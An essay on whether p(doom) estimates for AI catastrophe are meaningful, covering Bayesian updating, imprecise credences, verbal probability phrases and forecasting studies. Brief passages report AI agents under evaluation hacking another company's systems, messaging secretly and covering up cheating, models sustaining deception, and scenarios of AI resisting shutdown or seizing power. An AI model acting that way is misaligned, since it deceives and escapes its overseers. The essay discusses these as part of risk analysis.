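*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay posted on LessWrong in February 2026, makes this case in the most detail. It assumes reasoners with infinite computing power and flawless logic, so human bias plays no part in the argument. It calls a probability canonical if, given the available evidence, it is stable across all reasonable scientific frameworks. The chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical because new observations of its orbit make astronomers'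 estimates converge long before any impact, even if they started with different guesses.

The essay's example of a non-canonical case is a dispute between Bostrom and Yudkowsky over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares building AGI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die if nobody does anything. Yudkowsky replied with a parable that likened AGI to an incoming asteroid and Bostrom's reasoning to a cult's. Neither was calculating p(doom), and Bostrom worked through values from 1% to 99% without choosing one.

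The essay treats each outlook as a programming language for describing possible futures. Its ideal reasoners give simpler futures a higher starting probability, halving it for every extra bit a description needs. Which futures are simple depends on the language. In a language built around misaligned AI, a future in which a deceptive system kills everyone has a short description. In one built around surgery and life expectancy, that future needs a long description, while a future in which institutions adapt to AI needs a short one. Reasoners using these two languages therefore start with very different probabilities, and they will agree only if the evidence moves them to similar ones.

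### Why quiet years tell the two sides so little

In Bayesian reasoning, the odds after seeing evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The essay argues that for AI this ratio stays close to 1. A model in which AI kills everyone in 2040 and a model in which it never does can both predict everything that has happened so far, so history gives no reason to prefer either. The essay calls this evidential screening.

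The following calculation is an illustration and is not in the essay. Two groups of forecasters discussed later, one sceptical and one worried, gave median estimates of 0.12% and 20%. As odds, these are about 1 to 832 and 1 to 4. To move from the first to the second, a sceptic would need evidence about 208 times as probable if catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise.

A year without catastrophe is extremely weak evidence by comparison. If the 20% risk is spread evenly over 77 years, the chance of getting through the first year safely is 99.74%, compared with 99.998% under the 0.12% estimate. The likelihood ratio is about 0.997, so someone who thought both estimates equally likely to be right would now favour the lower one by about 50.1 to 49.9. If all 77 years passed without catastrophe, they would favour it by only about 56 to 44.

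The essay connects this to partial identification, an idea from the econometrician Charles Manski. A quantity is partially identified when the data can narrow it to a range but no further. Suppose a pollster asks a yes-or-no question, a fifth of people refuse to answer, and half of the rest say yes. The true share of yeses is somewhere between 40% and 60%, depending on how the people who refused would have answered. Polling ten times as many people won't narrow the range if a fifth of them still refuse. The essay argues that the history of AI likewise leaves a wide range of possible values for p(doom), and that a person's framework determines where in that range their estimate falls.

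A Bayesian might reply that an average over many models, including moderate ones, shouldn't depend much on the language. But according to the essay, a change of language can raise or lower the weight of a whole group of models at once. Suppose the risk is 20% in one group of models and 0.12% in another. If the high-risk group's description is ten bits shorter, that group gets 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much weight, and the average is 19.98%. If a different language gives the low-risk group the same advantage, the average is 0.14%.

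With an advantage of only one bit, however, the averages would be 13.4% and 6.7%, a much smaller disagreement. The essay shows that the gap can't exceed a limit set by the number of bits needed to translate one language into the other. But it doesn't estimate that number for any two views of AI, so it doesn't show whether the real disagreement is closer to ten bits or to one.

### When the same event moves people in opposite directions

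The essay argues that new evidence can also push people further apart. Its hypothetical example is an AI model that discovers many zero-day exploits, which are ways to attack software through flaws its makers don't yet know about. Someone with Yudkowsky's outlook might conclude that AI capabilities are growing faster than our ability to control them and raise their p(doom), while someone with Bostrom's might expect the scare to prompt regulators to act and lower theirs.

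In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents communicated secretly through message boards and covered up their cheating. Breakthrough Journal describes two common reactions to such reports. Some people see a new form of intelligence that threatens human existence, while others blame poor programming and bad security. The economist Noah Smith gives a third reaction in Shapira's interview *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*. He had raised his own estimate sharply, but he argued that incidents of rogue AI lower p(doom).

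A warning might also make things worse. Grossi (2025) suggests in *What are the odds?* that accidents such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island halted so much nuclear research that we still use old reactors, which are less safe than those we might have developed. A frightening AI incident could likewise lead governments to cut research. If AI then became powerful anyway, mostly by improving itself, our methods for overseeing it would be out of date.

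The essay models the gap between two people as a random walk, in which each piece of evidence either narrows or widens it. Going from 0.12% to 20% takes about 7.7 doublings of the odds. Suppose each piece of evidence changes the gap by half a doubling. If every piece narrows the gap, about 15 will close it. If 45% of them widen it, the expected number rises to about 154, and if 49% do, it is about 770. If more than half widen it, the two people may never agree.

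But people who interpret an event differently usually expect different things to follow. Anyone who lowers their p(doom) because they think an incident will alarm regulators is predicting that regulators will act. A few years later, everyone can check whether they did, and that can settle the argument even if the incident didn't.

### Whether the evidence really fails to discriminate

The essay's main weakness is its assumption that safe and doomed models predict the same history. It defines this situation as evidential screening and proves what follows from it, but doesn't show that it applies to AI. Its boldest claim is that even "a thousand years of safe AI" would not change people's starting views. Under the arithmetic above, if the 20% estimate implied a constant yearly risk for as long as people survived, a thousand years without catastrophe would favour the lower estimate by about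 13 to 1. Someone who predicts doom could avoid this result only by moving the predicted catastrophe later each time it failed to happen.

Years without a catastrophe are also some of the weakest evidence people could have. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists abilities that AI would have to improve greatly before people could lose control of it, including long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems couldn't cause a loss of control. People who see AI as a controllable tool and people who see it as an uncontrollable agent should make different predictions about whether these abilities will appear and whether AI systems will use them without being told to.

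Suppose the first group gives a 5% chance that a widely used system will repeatedly resist shutdown by 2030, and the second gives 50%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 10 in favour of the second view. If it doesn't, the ratio is about 0.53, which favours the first. Three independent results as strong as the first outcome would multiply the odds by 1,000, almost enough to cancel the ten-bit advantage in the earlier example. Successful alignment work could also count as evidence. Yudkowsky expects that willingness to accept correction won't carry over to more powerful systems, so he should be surprised if much more powerful systems keep accepting it.

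Some relevant evidence already exists. Lohn cites one result in which models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time and another in which they recommended tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. He notes that experts still don't know how society would respond to deceptive AI, or how far leaders would defer to an AI's advice in a real crisis. But he thinks studies like these gradually replace ignorance with measurable risks.

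An event can also be unprecedented and still have a canonical probability, as in the 1942 calculation of whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, which Homeland Security News Wire recounts. Bethe and Konopinski could settle that question because physicists agreed on what would make such a fire spread. People don't agree on how an AI catastrophe would come about, and this matters more than the lack of a precedent.

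The essay itself suggests that rival camps could agree in advance on some observable event that must come before doom, such as an AI acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources, and on which way it should move their estimates. Such an agreement would break the screening, and nothing in the essay's mathematics rules it out. The essay therefore shows only that evidence won't settle p(doom) for people who can't agree on what would count as evidence, which is a weaker claim than the one in its title.

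### Losses that nobody could confirm

The essay's other argument is about what the event is, and would apply even if everyone agreed about the evidence. Many estimates cover not only extinction but also existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The essay raises the question of what it would take to establish that such a loss was permanent.

A loss is permanent if there is some date after which humanity never recovers. Suppose an AI has ruled the world for a thousand years. Nobody could rule out a successful revolt in year 1,001, and after the revolt nobody could rule out the AI's return. So no finite stretch of history can confirm or refute a permanent loss. This makes the question harder to settle than the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. No general procedure can answer that for every program, but if a program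 does stop, someone who waits long enough will see it.

The essay argues that this undermines the probability itself. In practice, people would have to estimate it by simulating many futures and counting the doomed ones, and the program that does the counting must stop reading each future at some point. If a recovery were added just after that point to a future marked as doomed, the program would still mark it as doomed, which would now be a mistake. A longer program can make fewer mistakes, but the essay argues that each halving of the error takes another bit of information that neither computation nor data can supply. People would have to choose these bits themselves, and those who chose differently would be calculating the probabilities of different events.

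The smallest error that the theorem guarantees is far too small to affect anyone's p(doom). For a counting program K bits long, it is about 2⁻ᴷ, up to a constant. For a program of only 100 bits, that is less than one in 10³⁰. The real error could be much larger, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

Events that nobody could ever confirm can also have exact probabilities. Suppose a gambler starts with one chip, wins a chip with probability 2/3 in each round, loses one with probability 1/3, and stops only when broke. The chance of never going broke is exactly 1/2, although no number of rounds could prove that the gambler never will. The future of AI doesn't follow a known rule like this one, so the obstacle to estimating its probabilities is a lack of evidence about the rule, rather than the impossibility of confirming the outcome.

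The argument doesn't apply to extinction by a given date, because a simulation can run until a date such as 31 December 2100 and show whether anyone is alive. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is therefore unaffected. The argument does apply to Christiano's estimate of the chance that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future", but forecasters could replace "irreversibly" with a long period, such as 200 years under AI rule. That would be a slightly different event, but probably close enough for most purposes. People may also understand the same survey question differently, but that is a separate problem.

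### Ranges instead of single numbers

*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that AI poses a harder problem than Knight's, because nobody can list all the events that would need probabilities. Grossi shows how much an incomplete list can matter by reworking a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. In their model, humanity survives in any of four ways: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or people detect and disable the systems whose goals do. Someone with no idea about any of these might give each a 50% chance of working if the earlier ones fail, which makes p(doom) 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

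Grossi then changes the list without learning anything new about what AI will do. Some methods of detecting dangerous systems depend on safe AI or a successful ban, so they will be unavailable if those have failed. Accounting for this raises the result to 10.4%. Adding one unknown way to survive to the original four lowers the original result to 3.1%, and adding four lowers it to 0.39%. The highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of about 27, although the person claims the same ignorance throughout. This example illustrates the essay's point about frameworks more concretely than its discussion of programming languages does.

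Grossi concludes that p(doom) probably can't be given even a range, only a value that depends on unknown possibilities. This goes too far if the original 50% figures are right, because extra ways to survive can only lower the result, so 6.25% would be an upper limit. But he adds that unknown factors might make several safeguards fail together, in which case the 50% figures may be wrong too.

If evidence supports a range, some philosophers think people should hold an imprecise credence, a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Someone might hold every value from 0.12% to 20% and update each by Bayes' rule. Evidence ten times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not would move the range to between 1.2% and 71%. But someone who began with every value between 0 and 100% would end with the same range, and so would have learned nothing.

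The ends of the range therefore need reasons too. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* describes a 2022 survey in which experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. In a later survey that also counted extreme disempowerment, the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. A range that includes every expert's answer rules out almost nothing, so anyone who gives a narrower one needs a reason to leave some answers out.

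Lohn proposes that experts report their ignorance separately, by dividing a total of 1 into certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). He calls C the Belief in catastrophe and C + I its Plausibility, the part that no evidence counts against. If someone has seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank, the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6 and the Plausibility is 4/6. They might estimate the probability as 1/3, based on those three faces.

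An expert who says 25% could then mean C = 0.25 and N = 0.75, with no ignorance, or C = 0.001 and N = 0.003, with almost total ignorance. A policymaker would want to know which. But Lohn gets 25% from the second pair by dividing C by C + N, which leaves out the ignorance. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give about 50%.

There is also no single way to combine experts' estimates. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they don't know how to divide the remaining 85% and 80% between catastrophe and no catastrophe, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 0.32. If they assign all of the remainder to no catastrophe, it is 0.03 under one standard rule and 0.042 under another. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule is a serious shortcoming and that his method still tries to "quantify the unknowable". He defends the method mainly as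 a clearer way to communicate.

Wide ranges may also fail to guide action. If a safeguard is worth adopting whenever the risk is above 0.05%, someone whose range runs from 0.12% to 20% should adopt it. If it is worth adopting only when the risk is above 1%, the range doesn't determine whether they should. They could act on the worst case, but then they would make the same choice as someone who believed the risk was 20%.

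Philosophers who think credences should be single numbers make a similar objection using bets. Suppose someone's range for rain tomorrow is 20% to 80%. One bet pays £12 if it rains and costs £10 if it doesn't, and another does the reverse. A person who judges each bet separately by the least favourable probability in the range will refuse both, although taking both would guarantee a £2 profit.

Policymakers often can't wait for a better estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that doing nothing is also a choice, and that risk managers regularly have to use imprecise and contested probabilities. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets out several scenarios, including one in which people don't build unfriendly AI and the risk is below 0.01%, without predicting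 which is right. Such calculations can show which decisions depend on the number. For example, a policy's supporters need to choose between estimates of 0.12% and 20% only if the policy is worthwhile at 20% but not at 0.12%.

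## The case for stating a number anyway

People who defend stating a p(doom) usually concede that the evidence is poor. They argue that a vague word based on the same evidence is no better supported than a number and tells people less. Scott Alexander's blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) defends giving probabilities to one-time events, such as a Mars landing by 2050 or the destruction of humanity by AI this century.

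Alexander thinks a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much anyone knows about them. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that someone suspects is biased without knowing which way. He therefore thinks a "lightly held" opinion about AI can still be a probability. He adds that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (2024), a point-by-point reply by the hosts of the podcast Increments, calls his use of 50% insane. His main argument doesn't depend on that figure, because he thinks everyone knows something relevant, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world.

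Alexander also gives an example in which a team of forecasters called Samotsvety puts a president's chance of impeachment at 17%. Their forecasts are well calibrated, other good forecasters would reach a similar figure, they update it sensibly as news comes in, and an oil trader would do better by using it than by guessing. Alexander sees no reason not to call such a number the chance of impeachment. He writes that anyone who objects can call it a "shmrobability" instead, and he gives 20% as his own figure for AI destroying all humans before 2100.

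That last step doesn't follow, because nobody has shown that the 20% has those properties, which are what justify treating the 17% as a chance. Nobody can check the 20%'s calibration, and skilled forecasters who study the same question don't reach similar figures. But there are four other reasons to state a number, and they hold even if p(doom) is less trustworthy than a forecast of impeachment.

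### Decisions already depend on rough probabilities

A government that restricts AI to prevent extinction, or decides not to, has already made a rough judgement about the risk. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, makes this argument in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He says people in recent policy debates, including congressional hearings, assume that the risk is large enough to matter but rarely state the belief they are starting from.

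Suppose a safety measure costs £1 billion and would halve the risk of a disaster that would do £10 trillion of damage. The measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.02%. A minister who accepts these figures and rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that. But the decision alone doesn't reveal what the minister believes about the risk, because a minister who thinks the disaster would do only £100 billion of damage could reasonably reject the measure at any risk up to 2%. Stating the probability separately shows whether two people disagree about the risk or about the damage.

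*Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* replies that people can make decisions without calculating expected benefits. They can propose several options, criticise them, and choose the one that best withstands the criticism, spending more time on more important decisions. Many committees work roughly like this. But a common criticism of any expensive precaution is that the danger is too unlikely to justify it, and a committee can't judge that criticism without some idea of how unlikely the danger is.

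Karger wants policy debates to have a "reference set of probabilities", a published record of what experts and accurate forecasters believe. Both groups might be wrong, but a legislator could say she is much less worried than they are and explain why. He compares the record to surveys of economic forecasters, which have covered inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s.

In the 2022 tournament, domain experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. If extinction would nearly always involve such a catastrophe, the experts implicitly gave a catastrophe about a 30% chance of killing everyone, and the superforecasters about 11%. These ratios between group figures are rough, but they suggest that the groups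 disagree about both how likely a catastrophe is and whether humanity would survive one.

Karger is cautious about the figures themselves. He says researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the numbers may be too high or too low. He also thinks there is less evidence that people's subjective forecasts are useful than that weather forecasts are, and that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number". His comparison with inflation is also limited, because economists soon learn what inflation was.

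### Words hide disagreements

A phrase describing a probability can suggest different odds to its writer and its readers. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964), who sat on the board responsible for the US government's national intelligence estimates, recalls a March 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

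Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed on the sentence, what they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance of an attack on Yugoslavia.

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion to Kent's article, reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. Wark counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of people gave a probability within ten points of the most common answer. "Probably" passed, since 90% of analysts put it within ten points of 75%. "Serious possibility" failed because only 49% of analysts were within ten points of their most common answer, 60%, and the answers ranged from about 25% to 95%.

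Such misunderstandings can have serious consequences. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy thought this meant the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* to show why foreign-policy analysts should state probabilities as numbers.

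If two witnesses tell a committee that AI poses a "serious risk" of extinction, one might mean 1% and the other 50%. Stating a number doesn't settle how worried people should be. Lina Khan gave a figure of 15% and called herself techno-optimistic. But because she gave the figure, people who wouldn't call that optimistic could see that they disagreed with her choice of word and not necessarily with her estimate.

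Kent himself might not have given a p(doom). He and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table with five grades of probability, from "almost certainly not" at about 7% to "almost certain" at about 93%. They first tried eleven grades but decided the evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. They also reserved the word "possible", without a modifier, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Extinction by AI seems to fit this category.

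Wark found that readers didn't agree on what "possibly" meant either. The most common answer was 50%, and 53% of analysts were within ten points of it. But Wark recorded a range such as 10–90% as its midpoint, 50%, so some of those analysts may have meant that the word covered almost any probability. When a writer calls extinction "possible", readers therefore can't tell whether the writer thinks the odds are about even or has no idea what they are.

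### What rounding costs

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, and his colleagues tested whether fine distinctions between probabilities contain useful information. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The forecasts answered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

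The researchers then made these forecasts less precise by dividing the scale from 0 to 100% into equal ranges and replacing each forecast with the midpoint of its range. With two ranges, every forecast above 50% becomes 75%. This corresponds to an analyst writing "we judge" that something will or won't happen. Three ranges correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to a list of phrases from "remote" to "almost certain". They also tested the seven official phrases of 2015, whose ranges are unequal.

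Rounding a 95% forecast to 75% worsens its Brier score from 0.0025 to 0.0625 if the event happens and improves it from about 0.90 to 0.56 if it doesn't. So rounding helps forecasters who are overconfident and hurts those whose confident forecasts are usually right. On average, it hurt, and the table shows the average increase in the Brier score.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
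|---|---|---|
| Two ranges | 31.4% | 562% |
| Three ranges | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Seven official phrases | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their original scores were already very low. For forecasters as a whole, most of the loss in accuracy came from using only two or three categories, and using the official phrases reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The study is therefore good evidence against relying on an undefined phrase such as "serious risk", but weaker evidence against a short list of phrases with agreed meanings.

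The study doesn't show that precision helps in forecasting extinction. All its questions resolved, and people made their forecasts an average of only 76 days before the question closed. The lowest of the study's seven equal ranges ran from 0 to 14%, so it would include extinction estimates of both 0.01% and 10%. Rounding forecasts in that range made superforecasters' scores much worse. For forecasters as a whole, it worsened the average Brier score by 3.4%, but the median change was an improvement of 0.5%. The logarithmic scores can't show whether anyone could tell a risk of 1% from one of 0.01%, because the researchers counted a forecast of zero as 1%.

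### Numbers can contradict one another

Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that superintelligence will exist by 2050, and a 20% chance that it will cause human extinction if it does. To be consistent, they must then give at least a 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction at some point. The total could be higher, because AI might also cause extinction if superintelligence arrives after 2050 or never arrives.

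If the same person gives extinction by AI only a 1% chance, at least one of the three numbers has to change. They could keep the 1% by lowering the chance of superintelligence by 2050 to 5%, or the chance that it would cause extinction to 2%. The arithmetic doesn't show which estimate is wrong, but it does show that they conflict. Someone who had said that superintelligence was "quite likely", that it "might well" kill everyone and that extinction by AI was "unlikely" might never have noticed the conflict. Hickman's example of the power-grid attack shows the same benefit of using numbers.

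The same arithmetic can show where two groups disagree. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger describes a study that brought together people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it. At the start, the sceptics put the risk by 2100 at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%. (The calculations above use their medians of 0.12% and 20%.) But they gave similar chances, 90% and 88%, that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Assuming the risk comes only from such systems, the implied chance of disaster by 2100 if they are built is about 0.11% for the sceptics and 28% for the concerned group. The groups therefore disagreed mainly about what would happen after people built powerful AI. Karger adds that they may also have had different systems in mind, despite the careful definition.

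Combining rough guesses can also give a better answer than intuition. *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (Alexander, 2013) illustrates this with a well-known breast cancer screening problem. In the usual version, 1% of the women tested have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result to 9.6% of women without cancer. Of 10,000 women, 80 with cancer and about 950 without it test positive, so a woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, though most doctors say about 80%.

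Suppose a doctor doesn't know how common the disease is and guesses 5% instead of 1%. She would calculate a 30% chance of cancer, which is far too high but much closer than 80%. This works because she knows how accurate the test is and needs to guess only one number. Someone estimating p(doom) may have to guess every number, and may also leave out some of the ways humanity could survive.

A set of numbers can also be consistent but have no basis. Someone could draw 50% and 20% from a hat, multiply them and get a consistent estimate of 10%. Someone else could draw 1% and 1% and get 0.01%. Checking for consistency can reveal a mistake, but it can't show which of these two estimates is better.

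### Numbers leave a record

Kent also thought vague phrases let analysts avoid responsibility. An analyst who writes that an attack "seems" likely doesn't say to whom or why. Kent urged analysts to state the odds and make the judgement "unmistakably ours". Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, similarly recommend forecasting tournaments because participants have to replace "vague verbiage" with numbers. Someone who says AI "could" cause a disaster by 2030 can claim to have been right whatever happens.

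A single number doesn't make a forecaster accountable for the outcome, though. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who says there is a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses, which could reflect bad judgement or bad luck.

Stating a number lets other people question how an estimate changes. Dan Hendrycks raised his p(doom) from near 20% to above 80% in two years, which moved the odds from about 1:4 to more than 4:1. He should therefore be able to point to evidence at least 16 times as probable if doom is coming as if it isn't, or explain why his earlier estimate was mistaken. If he had said only that he was "worried" and later that he was "very worried", nobody could have worked out how strong his evidence needed to be. People can also check some of the estimates behind a p(doom). In 2051, they will be able to score a 50%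 forecast of superintelligence by 2050, provided they agree on what counts.

A public estimate also lets people look for the reasons behind it. Alexander compares citing Bengio's 20% to saying that climatologists believe in global warming. Neither is a complete argument, but a listener can learn from either that a knowledgeable person has reasons worth reading. The comparison overstates the weight of a single p(doom), because climatologists largely agree that global warming is real, whereas someone dismissing the risk from AI could cite LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01%. People may also use a stated p(doom) to sort one another into camps instead of asking for reasons.

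### The same 5% on different evidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, distinguish between the probability of an event and an analyst's confidence in that probability. An analyst might give a candidate a 50% chance of winning because a rigorous study shows a close race, or because she knows nothing about the race. They divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how wide the range of reasonable estimates is, and how much the estimate would change with new information.

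Suppose Ana and Ben both put the chance of extinction by AI at 5%. Ana has studied many kinds of evidence, and all of it points to a figure between 4% and 6%. Ben has read one article. He thinks there is a 10% chance that its argument is right, in which case the risk is 50%, and that otherwise the risk is close to zero. A study that tested the argument could move Ben's estimate to nearly 0% or to 50%, but it would hardly change Ana's. A government that shared Ben's view would have good reason to pay for the study before deciding on a policy, and one that shared Ana's would not.

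In an experiment by Friedman and Zeckhauser, each of the three parts of confidence affected how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions. In a second experiment, inexperienced forecasters recruited online could also tell the three parts apart. Forecasters could therefore report their confidence along with p(doom), and readers would probably understand the difference.

Confidence also affects what governments think they can justify. In 2007, US intelligence analysts were almost certain that a site in Syria was part of a nuclear weapons programme. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told President Bush this but said he had low confidence because he couldn't find the other facilities such a programme would need. Bush decided not to attack because his policy required an imminent threat. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a government needs evidence it can show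 the people its policy affects.

Alexander thinks a number doesn't need to convey how much evidence is behind it, because anyone who wants to know can ask. That works in conversation, but numbers often reach readers who can't ask the people who produced them. Kent describes how US analysts once had to produce tables showing how another country might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that didn't yet exist. The analysts printed across the tables, in red, that nobody should use them without the written warnings, in case somebody separated the two.

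## Objections to p(doom) from people who think the risk is high

Some of the people most worried about AI would rather nobody asked for p(doom), even with a statement of confidence attached. Yudkowsky, who puts the risk above 95%, spent two decades telling people to stop trading "AI timelines" at parties, meaning their guesses about when powerful AI will arrive. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which he complains that, just as they seemed to be listening, they began trading p(doom) instead. The safety researcher Neel Nanda declines to give a figure.

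### Yudkowsky's five objections

Yudkowsky wants estimates of doom to be conditional on action. A person might think the risk is high if governments do nothing and low if they take a specific action, and a single p(doom) averages over both cases.

He also objects that people with the same number may have very different models of what will happen. If two people both say 40%, one may expect an AI system to escape its developers and seize power, while the other expects terrorists to use AI to design several pandemics at once. Screening synthetic DNA orders would address much of the second person's worry but hardly any of the first's. A commenter on the thread compares p(doom) to an average. Two people who each have a list of numbers averaging seven may conclude that they agree, although one list could be 6 and 8 and the other 1 and 13. Comparing averages could then leave them more misled than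 before, when they at least knew that they hadn't seen each other's lists.

Yudkowsky also objects to using p(doom) in one's own thinking. He describes p(doom) figures as "pretty rough log-odds" and says that forcing a mind to express its intuitions in those terms "may do violence" to it, so he doesn't force his own to. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. On this scale, improving humanity's odds of survival from 1:10,000 to 1:1,000 is as large a step as improving them from 1:10 to 1:1, since both are tenfold. The first step lowers p(doom) from 99.99% to 99.9%, and the second lowers it from about 91% to 50%.

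Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had helped start the fashion for p(doom) himself with *Death with Dignity*, an April Fools' Day post that described success in terms of remote log-odds. Yudkowsky replied that the post was about fighting to change the log-odds and never tried to give an absolute number. His position is consistent, because someone can believe that a policy would multiply the odds of survival by ten without knowing the odds themselves. But the starting odds matter when the policy competes with other uses of the same money. The first of the two steps above adds about 0.09 percentage points to the chance of survival, and the second adds about 41.

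Yudkowsky also points out that most people lack the elementary training in calibration and prediction markets needed to give a meaningful answer. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* recommends that they give a range instead. Training probably wouldn't bring people closer to his view, though, since the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had some of the best calibration records and their estimates were far lower than his.

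Finally, he thinks people use p(doom) as "some sort of weird astrological sign", which makes it harder to think about the underlying questions without social pressure. A commenter who shares this dislike has seen people with high estimates dismiss anyone with a low one, and the reverse. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King wants people trying to reduce the risk to drop the term entirely. He thinks explicit probabilities sound strange to most people, who will reject a strange claim more readily when it is also phrased strangely. This conflicts with Kent's objection, because King prefers ordinary phrases such as "it's risky", and Kent found that different readers interpret such phrases differently.

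### What a single figure hides from a policymaker

The following example uses invented numbers. Maya thinks AI has a 60% chance of causing human extinction if development continues and a 10% chance if governments enforce a halt. She gives a halt a 20% chance of happening. Her overall estimate is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%.

Tom and Ines also give a halt a 20% chance and arrive at 50%, but they disagree with her about what a halt would achieve.

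| Forecaster | Risk if development continues | Risk under an enforced halt | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Tom | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ines | 45% | 70% | 50% |

Tom might believe that secret projects would continue during a halt, and Ines might believe that a halt would give the lead to the least careful developers. If a minister asked whether to support a halt, Maya would say yes, Ines would say no, and Tom would say it made no difference. The minister could not learn this from their p(doom) alone, because all three put it at 50%.

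A change in the overall figure is also hard to interpret. If Maya reads that a treaty is likely and raises her estimate of the chance of a halt from 20% to 40%, her p(doom) falls to 40%, although she has learned nothing about how dangerous AI is.

Even the conditional figures can mislead. Governments might agree to a halt only after an accident had shown that AI was more dangerous than they thought. Halts would then happen mainly in unusually dangerous futures, so the probability of extinction given a halt would overstate the risk if the government imposed one today. The minister needs to know what effect a halt would have now.

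Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, raised the problem in November 2025 in *AI Corrigibility Debate*, an episode of *Doom Debates*. When Shapira questioned him, he put the chance of doom at between 80% and 95%, but only "conditional on charging forth". Shapira said his own figure was 50% because he had already averaged over futures with and without a pause. The two figures could come from the same beliefs. If the risk is 80% without a pause and, say, 5% with one, someone who thinks a pause is 40% likely will put the overall risk at 50%. Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher who was also on the programme, had similar doubts about p(doom) and gave 90–99%, again assuming that people rush into building superintelligence.

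*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* suggests splitting the risk differently, into the risk of building superintelligence soon with present techniques and the risk all things considered. This separates the difficulty of the problem from the competence of the people dealing with it. One commenter objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the first figure could greatly exaggerate the danger, and that people would quote it as a forecast. Another commenter thinks it would be crazy to discuss AI takeover without ever giving an overall probability, but in practice relies mostly on probabilities conditional on whether AI systems scheme (secretly work against their developers) and whether a responsible company has a three-year lead.

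### Does a forecast of doom encourage fatalism?

Harms also told Shapira that probability is the wrong tool for a situation in which "we have power". A spectator can reasonably put odds on a match, but the players have to decide how to play. On this view, a person who announces that humanity has a 50% chance of dying treats a decision as an event outside human control. A low figure may mislead people too. If someone says 5% because they expect governments to stop any dangerous project, listeners may conclude that there are no dangerous projects to stop.

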